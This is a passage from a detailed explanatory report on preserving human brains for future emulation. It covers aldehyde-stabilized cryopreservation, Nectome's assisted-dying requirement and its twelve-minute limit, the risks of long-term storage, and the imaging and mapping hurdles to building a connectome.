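3. Raise the concentration of ethylene glycol, an antifreeze, slowly over several hours.
4. Cool the brain to about −135°C, where it becomes a glass.

Fixing a brain before adding antifreeze keeps it from decaying during the process, which leaves time for the concentration inside its cells to catch up with the concentration in its vessels. Fixation also seems to strengthen membranes and blood vessels, and may let antifreeze into cells more easily, though McKenzie and colleagues say nobody has fully established the mechanism.

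Song found that even very long perfusion left the brain dehydrated, because the blood-brain barrier still held back the antifreeze. The published method therefore includes sodium dodecyl sulphate, a detergent that makes the barrier more permeable. Song spent about nine months developing the procedure in rabbits, then adapted it to pigs in a day.

Song and Fahy published the method, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, in *Cryobiology* in 2015. They perfused whole rabbit and pig brains inside the skull, stored them at −135°C, rewarmed them and washed out the antifreeze. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *21st Century Medicine’s Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* describes a vitrified rabbit brain with no obvious shrinkage, whose fine structure looked almost identical to that of brains that had only been fixed. Earlier vitrification at 21st Century Medicine had shrunk brains to half their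 size.

ASC still changes the tissue, since glutaraldehyde can alter the shapes of proteins. A blocked vessel could also leave part of the brain without fixative or antifreeze.

A slower variant soaks a fixed brain in antifreeze instead of delivering it through the blood vessels. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, did this with three human brains and used CT scans to track the antifreeze as it spread. The antifreeze took about nine months to reach an even concentration throughout, and spread more slowly in white matter than in grey. They then stored the brains at −20°C, which is cold enough to slow decay but too warm for a glass to form. One brain removed after two months had no visible ice.

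The team tested the effect on fine structure in small samples of dog brain. In the first attempt, they loaded the antifreeze over a few days, and the white matter developed holes up to about 10 micrometres across, probably from ice. They then allowed more time and added glutaraldehyde. Two raters who did not know which samples had been in the freezer found no significant difference between those samples and ones kept in fixative. With only six samples in each group, the comparison could have detected only a large difference. The team has not yet examined the human brains under a microscope.

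### The preservation prizes

The Brain Preservation Foundation split its prize into one award for preserving a small mammal's brain and another for a large mammal's. Each required the whole brain to be preserved with a traceable connectome. Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC) won the first in 2016 with a rabbit brain and the second in 2018 with a pig brain.

One of its competitors used resin instead of vitrification and cold storage. According to John Smart in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Do We Need a Noncryogenic Brain Preservation Prize?*, a team led by Shawn Mikula fixed a mouse brain by immersion and embedded it in resin, which can keep tissue at room temperature. A few areas were poorly preserved, and the brain cracked as the resin dried, so it was disqualified under the rules. Smart thinks software could match up the two sides of a crack, an argument that would also apply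 to fractures in vitrified brains. Resin has other drawbacks for human use. Embedding extracts many fats, and no established method works on a whole human brain without slicing it.

The judging was unusually strict for this field. Kenneth Hayworth, the Brain Preservation Foundation's president, and Michael Shermer, one of its advisers, watched the rabbit procedure in September 2015. Hayworth saw the brain go into cold storage and come out solid the next day. The Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* describes him watching the pig brain being rewarmed and dissected. He looked for ice damage and found none. Song writes that Hayworth sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers whenever he was not watching them, then cut and imaged them himself at his laboratory.

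He used a microscope that repeatedly shaves a thin layer from a sample with a beam of ions and photographs the newly exposed surface. The stacked pictures form a three-dimensional image. Its resolution in these tests was 8 or 16 nanometres, compared with a typical synapse width of about 100 nanometres. Hayworth and Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist, traced neurons through the stacks and agreed that the wiring could be followed. The main flaw in the pig brain was abnormal clumps of fat inside cells, which did not seem to interfere with tracing.

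The Foundation had helped to fund the experiments, and its president was one of the two judges, so both had a stake in the result. The Foundation lessened the concern about bias by publishing the image data for others to check.

Sampling is a more serious limit. For the pig, Hayworth imaged one pseudo-randomly chosen location in each of four slices. The volumes imaged at 16-nanometre resolution total about 22,000 cubic micrometres, or one 45,000th of a cubic millimetre. He also imaged several other areas, with similar results. For the rabbit, the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* lists three such volumes, all from a single slice, and flat images of more regions.

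Random samples are good at detecting widespread damage but can easily miss local damage. If a fifth of a brain had lost its fine structure, four random locations would all miss the damaged part about 41% of the time. Large patches of failed perfusion might show up during dissection, but a small one could escape notice. It could still matter, because an axon can run for centimetres and a single break makes it untraceable. The prizes are therefore strong evidence that ASC can preserve wiring wherever the chemicals arrive as intended. Song presents them as evidence of a brain with "every synapse intact", but showing that would require scanning the whole brain.

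### The witnessed rat test

The prize procedure began while the animal was anaesthetised but still alive, and the law does not allow this to be done to people. Song therefore changed the procedure to start after death. Song later demonstrated the new version to Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was considering whether to support Nectome.

Song gave a rat heparin, a blood thinner, and then drugs to simulate medical aid in dying, in which a terminally ill person legally takes prescribed drugs to end their life. She waited five minutes after its heart stopped, to simulate the time surgery would take in a larger animal. Washing out the blood, fixing the brain and loading the antifreeze then took about nine hours. Critch watched throughout, and a visual check of the brain found no gross failure of perfusion.

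Song cut the brain in half. One hemisphere was kept at −32°C for about twelve hours to show that the antifreeze prevented ice. The other spent the same time in an oven at 60°C, where any chemical decay would be much faster. The next day, Critch used a random number generator to choose four slices from each hemisphere and took them to an electron microscopy facility in Berkeley. After consulting several neuroscientists, he judged that the brain was traceable and that the hot and cold slices were almost equally well preserved, and he recommended investing in the company.

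Because Critch chose the slices, Song could not have picked out the best tissue. The result is good evidence that the method can tolerate a five-minute delay in a rat and that the fixed structure is not fragile. But it comes from one animal with a brain of about two grams. The prize judges traced neurons through a three-dimensional volume, and Song's account does not mention anyone doing so for this brain. Her team has since reported similar results in pigs.

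### Storage for centuries

The oven was meant to simulate a longer period at room temperature. Song equates twelve hours at 60°C with at least a week at room temperature. This agrees with Garrood and colleagues' rule of thumb that most chemical reactions roughly halve in speed for every 10°C of cooling. Room temperature is about 40°C below the oven's, so reactions there should be 2⁴ = 16 times slower, and twelve hours in the oven would correspond to eight days.

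The same rule gives rough equivalents for colder storage, and for how long an oven test would need to last to represent a century:

| Storage temperature | Time represented by 12 hours at 60°C | Time at 60°C needed to represent 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 8 days | 6 years |
| 4°C | 24 days | 2 years |
| −20°C | 4 months | 5 months |
| −32°C | 10 months | 2 months |

On this estimate, the rat test is equivalent to less than a year of storage at −32°C. It shows that a warehouse could lose power for several days without ruining the brain, but it provides little evidence about whether the brain would last for centuries.

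Even a longer test would be hard to interpret. Heat speeds up different reactions by different amounts, so no single factor fits them all. Heating also cannot reproduce damage that occurs only in the cold, such as ice growth or cracking. An electron microscope mainly shows shapes, so a membrane could look normal after many of its molecules had changed.

The argument that ASC can preserve a brain for a century at −135°C is that molecules in a glass hardly move, so they have little opportunity to react or drift. The prize judges accepted this argument, although the rabbit brain they examined had been stored only overnight. Storage still depends on someone keeping the freezer running, but if it fails, fixation gives the custodian some time to repair it. The Brain Preservation Foundation expects no serious decay if a fixed brain warms up for a few days.

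Warmer storage has a longer record, though mostly in small specimens. Garrood and colleagues cite fixed brain sections that still reacted to antibodies after more than 20 years in antifreeze at −20°C. Antibodies bind to particular proteins, so they can be used to test whether molecules have survived as well as shape. Frozen mammoth remains have kept the fine structure of collagen for about 40,000 years, but collagen is a tough fibre, so its survival is weak evidence that synapses would survive.

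Fixed brains in unfrozen fluid have lasted for decades. *Fluid preservation in brain banking* (McKenzie, Nnadi and colleagues, 2024) concludes that their neural architecture survives in precise detail. *Robust immunohistochemical detection of α-synuclein, tau and amyloid-β in human brain tissue*, a study of 41 brains collected between 1946 and 1980, reports that antibodies could still detect three proteins associated with brain disease after up to 78 years. These proteins form durable clumps, so others may not last as well. *Perfusion fixation in brain banking* reports that antibodies stain several proteins more weakly after long storage in formaldehyde. The proteins may still be there, because continued cross-linking can hide the places where antibodies attach. Anyone examining the brain later would then need another way to identify them.

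*Biostasis*, a research roadmap for preservation and revival, says it is "far from guaranteed" that fluid will protect cells and molecules for centuries. It recommends ageing fixed brains artificially at higher temperatures to find out how they deteriorate. By the rule of thumb above, simulating a century in a refrigerator would take about two years at 60°C. For the test to be informative about memory, researchers would need to photograph the synapses and also measure the proteins and fats there.

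## Preserving people after a real death

The animals used in the prize-winning preservations still had a working circulation when the procedure began. A human patient's heart must stop first, often at the end of an illness that has already deprived the brain of oxygen. Premise 2 therefore depends on how quickly an unprotected brain loses its structure and how long its blood vessels can still carry preservative chemicals.

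### After the heart stops

Neurons without oxygen digest themselves slowly enough that much of their structure is still visible hours after circulation stops. The blood vessels are the more urgent problem. Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, explains in his April 2026 essay *Nectome* that the cells lining the capillaries swell when they lack oxygen, which narrows the channels, traps blood cells and causes clots. This is called "no-reflow" because fluid can't get through even after someone restores the pressure. Harms visited Nectome and bought two preservations from it, so he has a stake in its success.

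He says no-reflow begins within a few minutes at normal temperatures and by 15 minutes has cut off most of the brain more or less permanently, even in a patient on blood thinners. The small arteries that run down into the cortex and white matter have no backup routes, so one blockage can leave all the tissue beyond it without fixative.

"Permanently" may be too strong, because researchers have pumped a specially designed fluid through pig brains several hours after circulation stopped and found that blood vessels responded to drugs and some synapses became active again. But preservation requires fluid to reach every region, which a partial recovery of flow does not guarantee.

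Cold lengthens the time a brain can survive without blood flow. A few people have survived at least an hour without it after falling into freezing water. A cryonics team can try to imitate this by chilling a patient and keeping oxygenated blood moving, but only if the team is already at the bedside. Harms thinks that for most cryonics clients, more than a day passes between legal death and cryopreservation.

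### The pig study and the twelve-minute rule

Aurelia Song, Nectome's founder, originally thought people might have a window of about two hours after death, long enough for the company to work with hospices. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, she writes that experiments on rats reduced the estimate to twelve minutes and led her to add a blood thinner. Nectome then adapted the procedure to pigs, whose brains and circulation resemble those of humans, and released the results as a preprint in March 2026.

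Clark's *Huge leap for brain preservation* (2026) reproduces in full a New Scientist report on the experiment. The team inserted a tube into the pig's heart about 10 minutes after cardiac arrest, flushed out the blood, and pumped in aldehydes followed by antifreeze. They cooled the brain to about −32°C and examined samples from its outermost layer under a microscope. In early attempts, perfusion began about 18 minutes after death, and the cells were clearly damaged. When the team cut the delay to just under 14 minutes, the neurons and synapses were in excellent condition.

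News reports and the company's own posts give different time limits, partly because they refer to different animals and different steps:

| Time after the heart stops | What it refers to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 minutes | Insertion of the tube into the heart | Pigs |
| 12 minutes | Nectome's limit for starting a preservation | Mainly rats |
| Just under 14 minutes | Start of perfusion, with good results | Pigs |
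| About 18 minutes | Start of perfusion, with clear damage | Pigs |

The pig results show one delay that worked and one that failed, so the limit for pigs could be anywhere between the two. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) and Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) both treat 14 minutes as the limit, which is more exact than the results allow. Nectome's twelve-minute rule leaves a small margin below the longest delay that worked.

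The rule makes most sense as a deadline for getting fluid into the body. If it were a deadline for the first incision, even a fast operation could delay perfusion past 16 minutes, longer than any delay that has worked in pigs. Song reports completing the surgery on a pig in four and a half minutes. The same speed in a human would leave about seven and a half minutes for someone to pronounce death and for staff to move the patient and begin surgery.

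Song says that three-dimensional images of the pig tissue "appear traceable". She also shows a larger area of well-preserved cerebellum, though at the much lower resolution of a light microscope. These results are good for the places examined, but they are weaker evidence about deep white matter, where a blocked artery could cause damage that surface samples would miss.

Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* describes the conditions as "near–real-world", but Harms points out that the pigs were young and healthy, without dementia or hardened arteries. As far as he knows, they also did not die from swallowing the drugs that a human patient would take. He gives a 45% chance that full perfusion will prove impossible in at least a quarter of human cases. This is one sympathetic observer's guess, but his reasons are sound, since disease and a slow death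 could both damage the vessels before the twelve minutes begin.

### Human brains after longer delays

Nectome's early work on human bodies involved much longer delays. MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* reported in 2018 that the company had obtained the body of an elderly woman and begun preserving her brain two and a half hours after death. She was not a Nectome client, and her body came from a firm that arranges donations to science.

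Song's best human result came from a 46-year-old man with ALS who died with medical assistance and had donated his body to research. Song began perfusion about 90 minutes after his death. Some regions were not perfused at all. Even in a region that was, the tissue around a capillary had swollen with fluid, and the fine mesh of nerve fibres looked indistinct. Hayworth, who had judged the preservation prizes, reviewed the images and did not think the tissue was traceable. Song calls it the best-preserved whole human brain she has ever seen, and says that every other human brain she preserved after an appreciable delay was also untraceable.

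Brain banks, which store tissue for research, routinely work with longer delays than this, and their samples keep many features. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in her early fifties, also with ALS, who died by assisted suicide at home in Germany. Staff at the authors' hospital, which preserves brains itself, had her body at 0°C within six hours and removed the brain after 20. They soaked it in formaldehyde for two weeks, then took a core of tissue less than a millimetre wide from the back of the brain. Synapses were still visible, along with the packets of signalling chemicals inside them, but holes had formed throughout the surrounding tissue. In two similar cases, a mortician and a public prosecutor caused delays of more than 24 hours, and the decay was obvious to the naked eye.

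These results are compatible with Song's. Soaking a brain does not require open blood vessels, so no-reflow does not affect it, and the surface can be in fair condition while the deeper parts decay. Recognising a synapse in one image is also much easier than following a thin axon through thousands. The myelinated axons that brain-bank researchers traced after delays of up to 27 hours are among the easiest to follow. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue*, write that imperfect preservation is common in brain banks and may make tissue unsuitable for some kinds of research. Their example of research on neural circuits is connectomics, the mapping of neurons and their connections.

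Some supporters of preservation doubt that a brain has to be traceable. A broken axon leaves two ends, and a future analyst might match them by position, thickness and molecular contents. In *Less Dead* (2026), Song accepts that no physical process truly destroys information and that a superintelligence might be able to reconstruct damaged tissue, but objects that nobody knows whether a badly damaged brain still holds enough information in an accessible form.

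The dispute is about whether brains that were wired differently in life would still look different after decay. If two different wiring patterns leave the same remains, no analyst can tell which one was there. To show that inference works, its defenders could label some neurons in a living animal, record their connections, let the brain decay for a few hours after death, and ask a team that had not seen the record to reconstruct the connections. Supporters of the strict standard would have to show that such reconstructions fail even with good molecular data, and they have not done so. Nectome would need to show traceable tissue from randomly chosen brain regions in people who died in the way its clients will. Until someone runs these tests, untraceable tissue should count as doubtful. That is a reason to avoid delay where possible, but it does not show that a brain preserved late is worthless.

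### Why the time limit leads to medical aid in dying

Almost nobody who dies naturally could meet a twelve-minute limit. The timing of a natural death is hard to predict, and failing circulation may injure the brain for hours beforehand. Nectome therefore accepts no emergency cases and requires clients to use medical aid in dying, so that its staff can be ready at a planned time.

Oregon, where Nectome plans to work, accepts patients from other states. As Harms describes the rules, two doctors must agree that the patient has less than six months to live. The patient must ask aloud for life-ending drugs, make a written request before witnesses, and confirm the request at least 15 days after first making it. The patient must then mix and swallow the drugs; a doctor cannot inject them. Nectome's staff would wait in another room until a nurse pronounced death. Borys Wróbel, the company's chief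 scientist, told New Scientist that an independent doctor would have to prescribe the drugs.

Swallowed drugs vary in how quickly they cause death. Harms imagines a typical death taking about 50 minutes but says it can take hours. *Less Dead* bases the twelve-minute limit on "a quick respiratory death", so a slow decline in breathing could use up some of the brain's tolerance before the heart stops. Injected drugs, which Canada, Spain and the Netherlands allow, would be faster and more predictable. Connecting the pumps while the heart is still beating would avoid the gap altogether, but Oregon law also rules this out.

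The requirement excludes anyone who dies suddenly, such as from an accident or a heart attack. It also excludes most people with advanced dementia, because they can no longer make a valid request by the time they have six months to live. Some people live where assisted dying is illegal and are too ill to travel, and others object to it on principle. Harms estimates that, leaving money aside, about three quarters of Americans could in theory qualify if they were willing to shop around for pessimistic doctors, but the two-doctor rule is meant to prevent that. He also observes that about half of Medicare patients die in hospice, which requires a similar prognosis, and this is a firmer starting point for an estimate.

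People outside these limits can choose a provider with a looser standard. Sparks Brain Preservation, a non-profit in Oregon, offers on its sales page, *Services*, to fly technicians to a cooperative funeral home after a death, or to use a local pathologist if that saves time. Its clients are relying on later technology to interpret tissue that may not be traceable.

### The risk of dying too early

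Preservation gives a sick person a new reason to die sooner. Dementia or a growing tumour destroys more of the brain each month, so someone who cared only about preservation would choose to die while still fairly well. German and colleagues separate this motive from the usual wish to end suffering. They worry that people might give up good months of life, or feel pressure from relatives or lack of money.

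Some evidence suggests that assisted dying does not shorten lives by much. German and colleagues cite Dutch records showing that a quarter of ALS deaths between 2012 and 2020 were assisted, and that these patients did not die significantly sooner than others with the disease. Most chose to die at an advanced stage. But they did not expect an earlier death to improve their chance of revival, so the finding may not apply to Nectome's clients.

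For organ donation, German and colleagues suggest that doctors approve an assisted death before anyone assesses the patient as a donor, and that the teams responsible for these two steps be independent. Nectome's business does not easily fit that order because it sells preservations in advance, so a client may have bought one years before asking to die. Harms also expects the company to give clients a list of doctors who are comfortable with the procedure. Independent doctors could still refuse a request, but they would often meet patients who had already made up their minds.

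Blood thinners raise a smaller version of the same problem. They have to be given while the patient is still alive, but they relieve no symptoms and increase the risk of bleeding. The usual objection to them in organ donation is that they benefit only the recipient, but German and colleagues point out that in preservation the intended beneficiary is the patient.

Several philosophers have argued that preservation avoids some of the moral objections to assisted dying, because its purpose is to keep the patient in existence. The strength of this argument depends on how likely revival is. If the chance is very small, the procedure is in practice an assisted death, and the ordinary objections apply in full. Doctors still seem fairly open to preservation. In the American survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 58.1% agreed that it could be consistent with compassionate care and 20.1% disagreed.

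The law can also ruin a preservation that everyone involved supports. In Germany, an assisted death counts as non-natural, so the body can't be released without approval from the police and a prosecutor, who can order an autopsy that would destroy the brain's structure. German and colleagues propose a single hospital unit where the death, the legal checks and the preservation would take place, but this would need new legislation.

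### Accreditation and the first clients

When Harms wrote in April 2026, Nectome had never carried out its full procedure on a client and was still looking for a house near Portland to turn into a preservation centre. In May, Hoodline reported that the company intended to invite terminally ill volunteers within months. No report of a first client seems to have appeared by early December.

The Brain Preservation Foundation used to oppose offering any method to patients. In *BPF Video Series Episode 1 of 8*, it said that ethicists, doctors and lawyers should be involved in any public service, particularly one that used assisted dying. Its more recent *Setting standards for brain preservation quality* proposes a way for providers to earn accreditation:

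1. The provider submits its protocol, including the ways it might fail and how staff would detect failure.
2. It proves the method on large animals, or on people who donated their brains for complete dissection.
3. It registers each accredited human case in advance and publishes the results.

In each case, the provider would scan the brain to check whether chemicals had reached all of it, and examine a few tiny samples under a high-powered microscope. The scan can reveal a large region that received no fluid, but the microscope is needed to show whether synapses are intact. A public record of failures would be valuable because customers never find out whether their preservation worked.

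The scheme has gaps. Its standards assume that the brain was in good condition before the procedure, which often won't be true of dying patients. Accredited providers could still take unregistered emergency cases, and the Foundation has no legal power over anyone. The Foundation is also close to Nectome, the company most likely to apply. It awarded Song both of its prizes, and she has asked Hayworth to be heavily involved in certifying Nectome. The company hoped to gain accreditation in 2026, but there is no sign that any provider has been accredited yet.

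### Keeping a brain for a century

Premise 3 requires stable tissue and a custodian. Nectome plans to store whole bodies at −32°C, much warmer than the −135°C at which the prize-winning brains became glass. Industrial freezers can reach −32°C, whereas storage near −135°C usually depends on regular deliveries of liquid nitrogen. The warmer temperature also avoids cracking, and the antifreeze should prevent ice.

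The drawback of warmer storage is that molecules can still move, so the argument about glass that persuaded the prize judges does not apply. Future Timeline reports a projection by Nectome's team that a brain kept at about −35°C might take some 6,000 years to lose 0.1% of its important molecular structure. If reactions halve in speed for every 10°C of cooling, this is equivalent to about 130 years at room temperature. Nobody has watched a preserved brain for that long, and the team could have overlooked a reaction in its chemistry-based projection.

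In the 1970s, bodies in the care of the Cryonics Society of California thawed in a cemetery vault at Chatsworth after the money for their upkeep ran out. Nectome intends to avoid this by collecting the money in advance and passing each client to a separate non-profit with an endowment of about a hundred times the yearly cost of storage. A return of 1% a year above inflation would then cover that cost. The non-profit and the permanent storage site were still plans when Harms visited, and he worried that the company had too little money and nobody with a background in running a business.

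Nectome also asks clients what it should do if it is about to lose control of their bodies, for example after a change of government. Clients can choose cremation or ask to stay preserved even if Nectome cannot control what happens next. These instructions are useful only if the company sees the loss coming and has time to act.

Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long wait. If the chance of losing a brain is the same every year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the yearly chance of loss:

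| Yearly chance of loss | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 2% |

The hundred-year column roughly matches the neuroscientists' median estimate of 2125 for the first human emulation. The record of past organisations is weak evidence for which row to use. Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, the two largest cryonics organisations, have each been preserving people for about 50 years, but an organisation with a 2% yearly chance of failure would have a 36% chance of lasting that long. Judging by these two also leaves out the cryonics organisations that closed.

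The real risk will change over time. A new company is probably most fragile in its first years, and a war could destroy several storage sites at once. But a brain can survive its custodian's failure if another organisation takes it in. Fixation should allow more time for that transfer, because Nectome expects a preserved body to last for months at room temperature, whereas a cryonics patient preserved without fixation would start to decay soon after thawing.

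One Nectome customer, commenting on *Less Dead*, would rather have their body stored in a permafrost borehole than kept by any organisation. At the borehole's temperature of −12°C, chemical reactions would run about four times as fast as in Nectome's freezers, but the body would not depend on anyone to keep the power on.

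## From a preserved brain to a running emulation

Premise 4 holds that future engineers can scan a preserved brain and run the result as an emulation. They would have to image the tissue finely enough to show every synapse, turn the images into a map of neurons and connections, and build a working model from the map. Researchers have already imaged and mapped a fly's whole brain, and the main obstacles to doing the same for a human are size and cost. Modelling is much less certain, because a wiring map leaves out a good deal of what determines how neurons behave.

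*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes all three steps in detail. Philip Shiu, a co-author, also works at Eon Systems, a brain-emulation company, so he has a stake in the field's prospects.

### Imaging every synapse

The gap between two neurons at a synapse is about 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across. To follow them, researchers want each voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) to measure no more than 10 to 20 nanometres per side. Hayworth used 8-nanometre voxels for some of his prize images. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ cubic nanometres, so at that resolution it would contain:

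1.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ 8³ ≈ 2.3 × 10²¹ voxels

At one byte per voxel, the images would fill about 2.3 zettabytes, or 2.3 billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the world's digital storage in 2025, so one brain would take up about a seventh of it. But doubling the width of each voxel would cut the data to an eighth, and one compression method has shrunk such images 128-fold without harming later tracing. That compression alone would reduce the 2.3 zettabytes to about 18 exabytes (18 million terabytes), which a few of the largest data centres could hold.

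Time is a harder problem. Almost every synapse-level map so far has come from electron microscopes. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals that make cell membranes visible. They then either cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image each one, or image a block while shaving it away, as Hayworth did for the preservation prizes. An ion beam like his removes layers only 5 to 20 nanometres thick. A diamond knife cuts thicker layers but covers large areas faster.

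The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and average 100 to 200 million voxels a second after allowing for stoppages. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of them would take about four years to scan a mouse brain at 10 nanometres. They cite an estimate that a human brain would take 30,000 microscopes a decade. An advanced microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, so the microscopes alone would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion at present prices.

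The stain also has to reach the middle of the sample. Osmium tetroxide, the usual choice, penetrates slowly and changes the tissue's volume, which can crack a large piece. *ODeCO*, a protocol from Lichtman's laboratory at Harvard, uses 12 steps to stain a whole mouse brain without cracks. The laboratory worked out the steps using time-lapse X-ray images. A human brain is nearly 3,000 times larger, so technicians would probably have to cut it into slabs before staining it. Clean cuts are harder to make in bigger brains, and any tissue lost at a cut leaves a gap in every axon that crossed it.

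Expansion microscopy uses a light microscope instead of an electron microscope. Researchers embed fixed tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue's molecules apart evenly, so details that were too small for a light microscope to resolve become visible. Routine methods enlarge tissue 4 to 16 times, and the newest enlarge it 40 times or more.

A version called LICONN, published in 2025, resolved details of about 20 nanometres across and 50 nanometres in depth in mouse brain tissue. It also showed which of several marker proteins were present at each synapse and revealed gap junctions, direct electrical links between cells that electron microscopes often miss. Both kinds of information would be very useful for building a model. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours, so one such microscope would need about 890,000 years to image a human brain. The microscopes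 are ordinary and fairly cheap, and faster optics should help, but nobody has expanded anything close to a whole human brain.

X-rays can pass through several millimetres of tissue, so using them would reduce the number of cuts. They have to come from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright beams. SYNAPSE, a consortium of Asian and Australian facilities, can image one cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to cover a human brain in a little over two years. But its 300-nanometre resolution shows only cells and long fibres, not individual synapses. Other groups have resolved synapses with X-rays in small samples. Finer detail requires more radiation, which eventually damages the tissue.

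Unlike X-ray imaging, which usually leaves a sample usable for another method, sectioning and expansion could destroy the only copy of a person's brain if the scan fails. According to *Less Dead*, Nectome asks its clients whether they want to restrict "destructive uploading". They can, for example, ask it to wait a century, or until 1,000 other people have been through the process and liked the result.

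### Turning images into a wiring map

Software lines up the images and assigns voxels to cells. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two neurons into one, and either error makes the map of connections wrong.

Even rare mistakes are serious because axons are so long. Some human axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spine, and at 20 nanometres per image, a single millimetre of axon passes through 50,000 images. If the software follows the axon correctly from one image to the next 99.99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete the millimetre only 0.7% of the time (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). To succeed 90% of the time, it could make only about one mistake in 475,000 images. This calculation is only a rough guide because real mistakes tend to cluster where images are missing or misaligned.

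Proofreading, or correcting the software's output by hand, took about 19 minutes per neuron for the fly brain map published in 2024. Zanichelli and colleagues put the time for one large neuron in the mouse cortex at about 40 hours, which covers only the nearby branches of its axon.

PATHFINDER, which Google released in 2025, could remove much of this work. It generates many possible ways of joining the fragments of a neuron, then uses another model to check whether each result is shaped like a real neuron. On high-quality images of mouse brain, it sped up proofreading 84-fold. But it was trained on healthy tissue, so it may do worse on neurons deformed by disease or a slow death.

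Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If this refers to hours of human checking, a mouse brain would still take nearly 7 million hours. A human brain would take about 18 billion hours, or 9 million years of full-time work. The improvement makes a mouse brain feasible for a large project, but a human brain would need almost complete automation.

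E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method gives each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, so software can match two pieces of the same cell even if the tissue between them is missing. Schons counts the method among the advances that have made a map of the mouse brain affordable. The method cannot help people who have already been preserved, because neurons must be alive to make the proteins.

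### The maps so far

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September, presents the largest complete map, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, one of the laboratories involved, puts the human labour at 44 years, even with AI doing much of the tracing. That works out to about half an hour per neuron.

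| Tissue | Contents | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Whole worm, 1986 | 302 neurons | Complete, traced by hand |
| Female fly brain (FlyWire), 2024 | About 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses | Complete, with 33 person-years of proofreading |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 166,700 neurons | Complete, with 44 person-years of labour |
| 1 mm³ of mouse visual cortex (MICrONS), 2025 | About 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | About 2% of neurons fully proofread |
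| 1 mm³ of human temporal cortex, 2024 | About 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses | 104 neurons proofread at release |

Mapping the female fly brain took 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). The human sample, which surgeons removed while treating a patient for epilepsy, is less than a millionth of a brain, yet its images fill 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes).

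The next target is the mouse. The US National Institutes of Health began a programme in 2023 that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

Cost estimates for mapping a whole mouse brain have fallen sharply. Schons cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that estimated $200 million to $300 million for imaging, $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, and a timeline of up to 17 years. He now thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough, although elsewhere in the same essay he puts the first mouse map in the "low hundreds of millions". Both of his figures assume that software will do nearly all the proofreading.

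For a human, Schons multiplies the mouse figure by about 1,000, which gives roughly $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each one after it. He estimates that the first complete human emulation, by the late 2040s, will cost only tens of billions, so he must expect mapping costs to drop further. He allows for costs ten times higher and a delay of 20 to 50 years. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* (2026) describes a complete human map as currently far beyond technical and economic feasibility.

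A government might pay tens of billions of dollars to map one brain as a research project, but nobody would pay that much for each of several thousand people in storage. Preservation is therefore a workable route to emulation only if mapping becomes far cheaper after it first becomes possible.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A modeller who knows every connection in a brain still has to work out what each connection does. Electron microscope images reveal little about molecules, so the modeller has to find much of the missing information in other ways:

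| What the model needs | What fixed tissue might reveal |
|---|---|
| The sign of each synapse (whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron) | Marker proteins, or features of the synapse that let software predict its signalling chemical |
| The strength of each synapse | Its size and its receptors |
| The ion channels that govern when a neuron fires | The channels themselves, if someone can label them all |
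| Chemical signals that spread beyond synapses | The receptors that detect them |
| The rules by which synapses change during learning | The results of past learning, but not the rules |

Earlier evidence suggests that fixation should keep most of the relevant molecules, but current methods may not be able to read enough of them. The best expansion methods can label about 20 proteins in the same tissue, while Schons thinks a faithful model might need hundreds of kinds of molecular label.

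Modellers usually fill such gaps by recording living neurons and adjusting the model until its activity matches, but a preserved brain has no activity to record. Recording the brain before death would not help much, because the best human recordings follow up to about 100 neurons at once, for 10 to 20 minutes during surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.

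The alternative is to learn the rules from other brains. If researchers record the activity of an animal's neurons and then map its brain, they can find out which physical features predict how a neuron behaves. A 2021 study did this in slices of mouse cortex and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus are attempting it for a whole larval zebrafish. They recorded about 70,000 of its neurons while it was behaving, then scanned its brain. Schons wrote that the researchers expected to finish the map in 2026.

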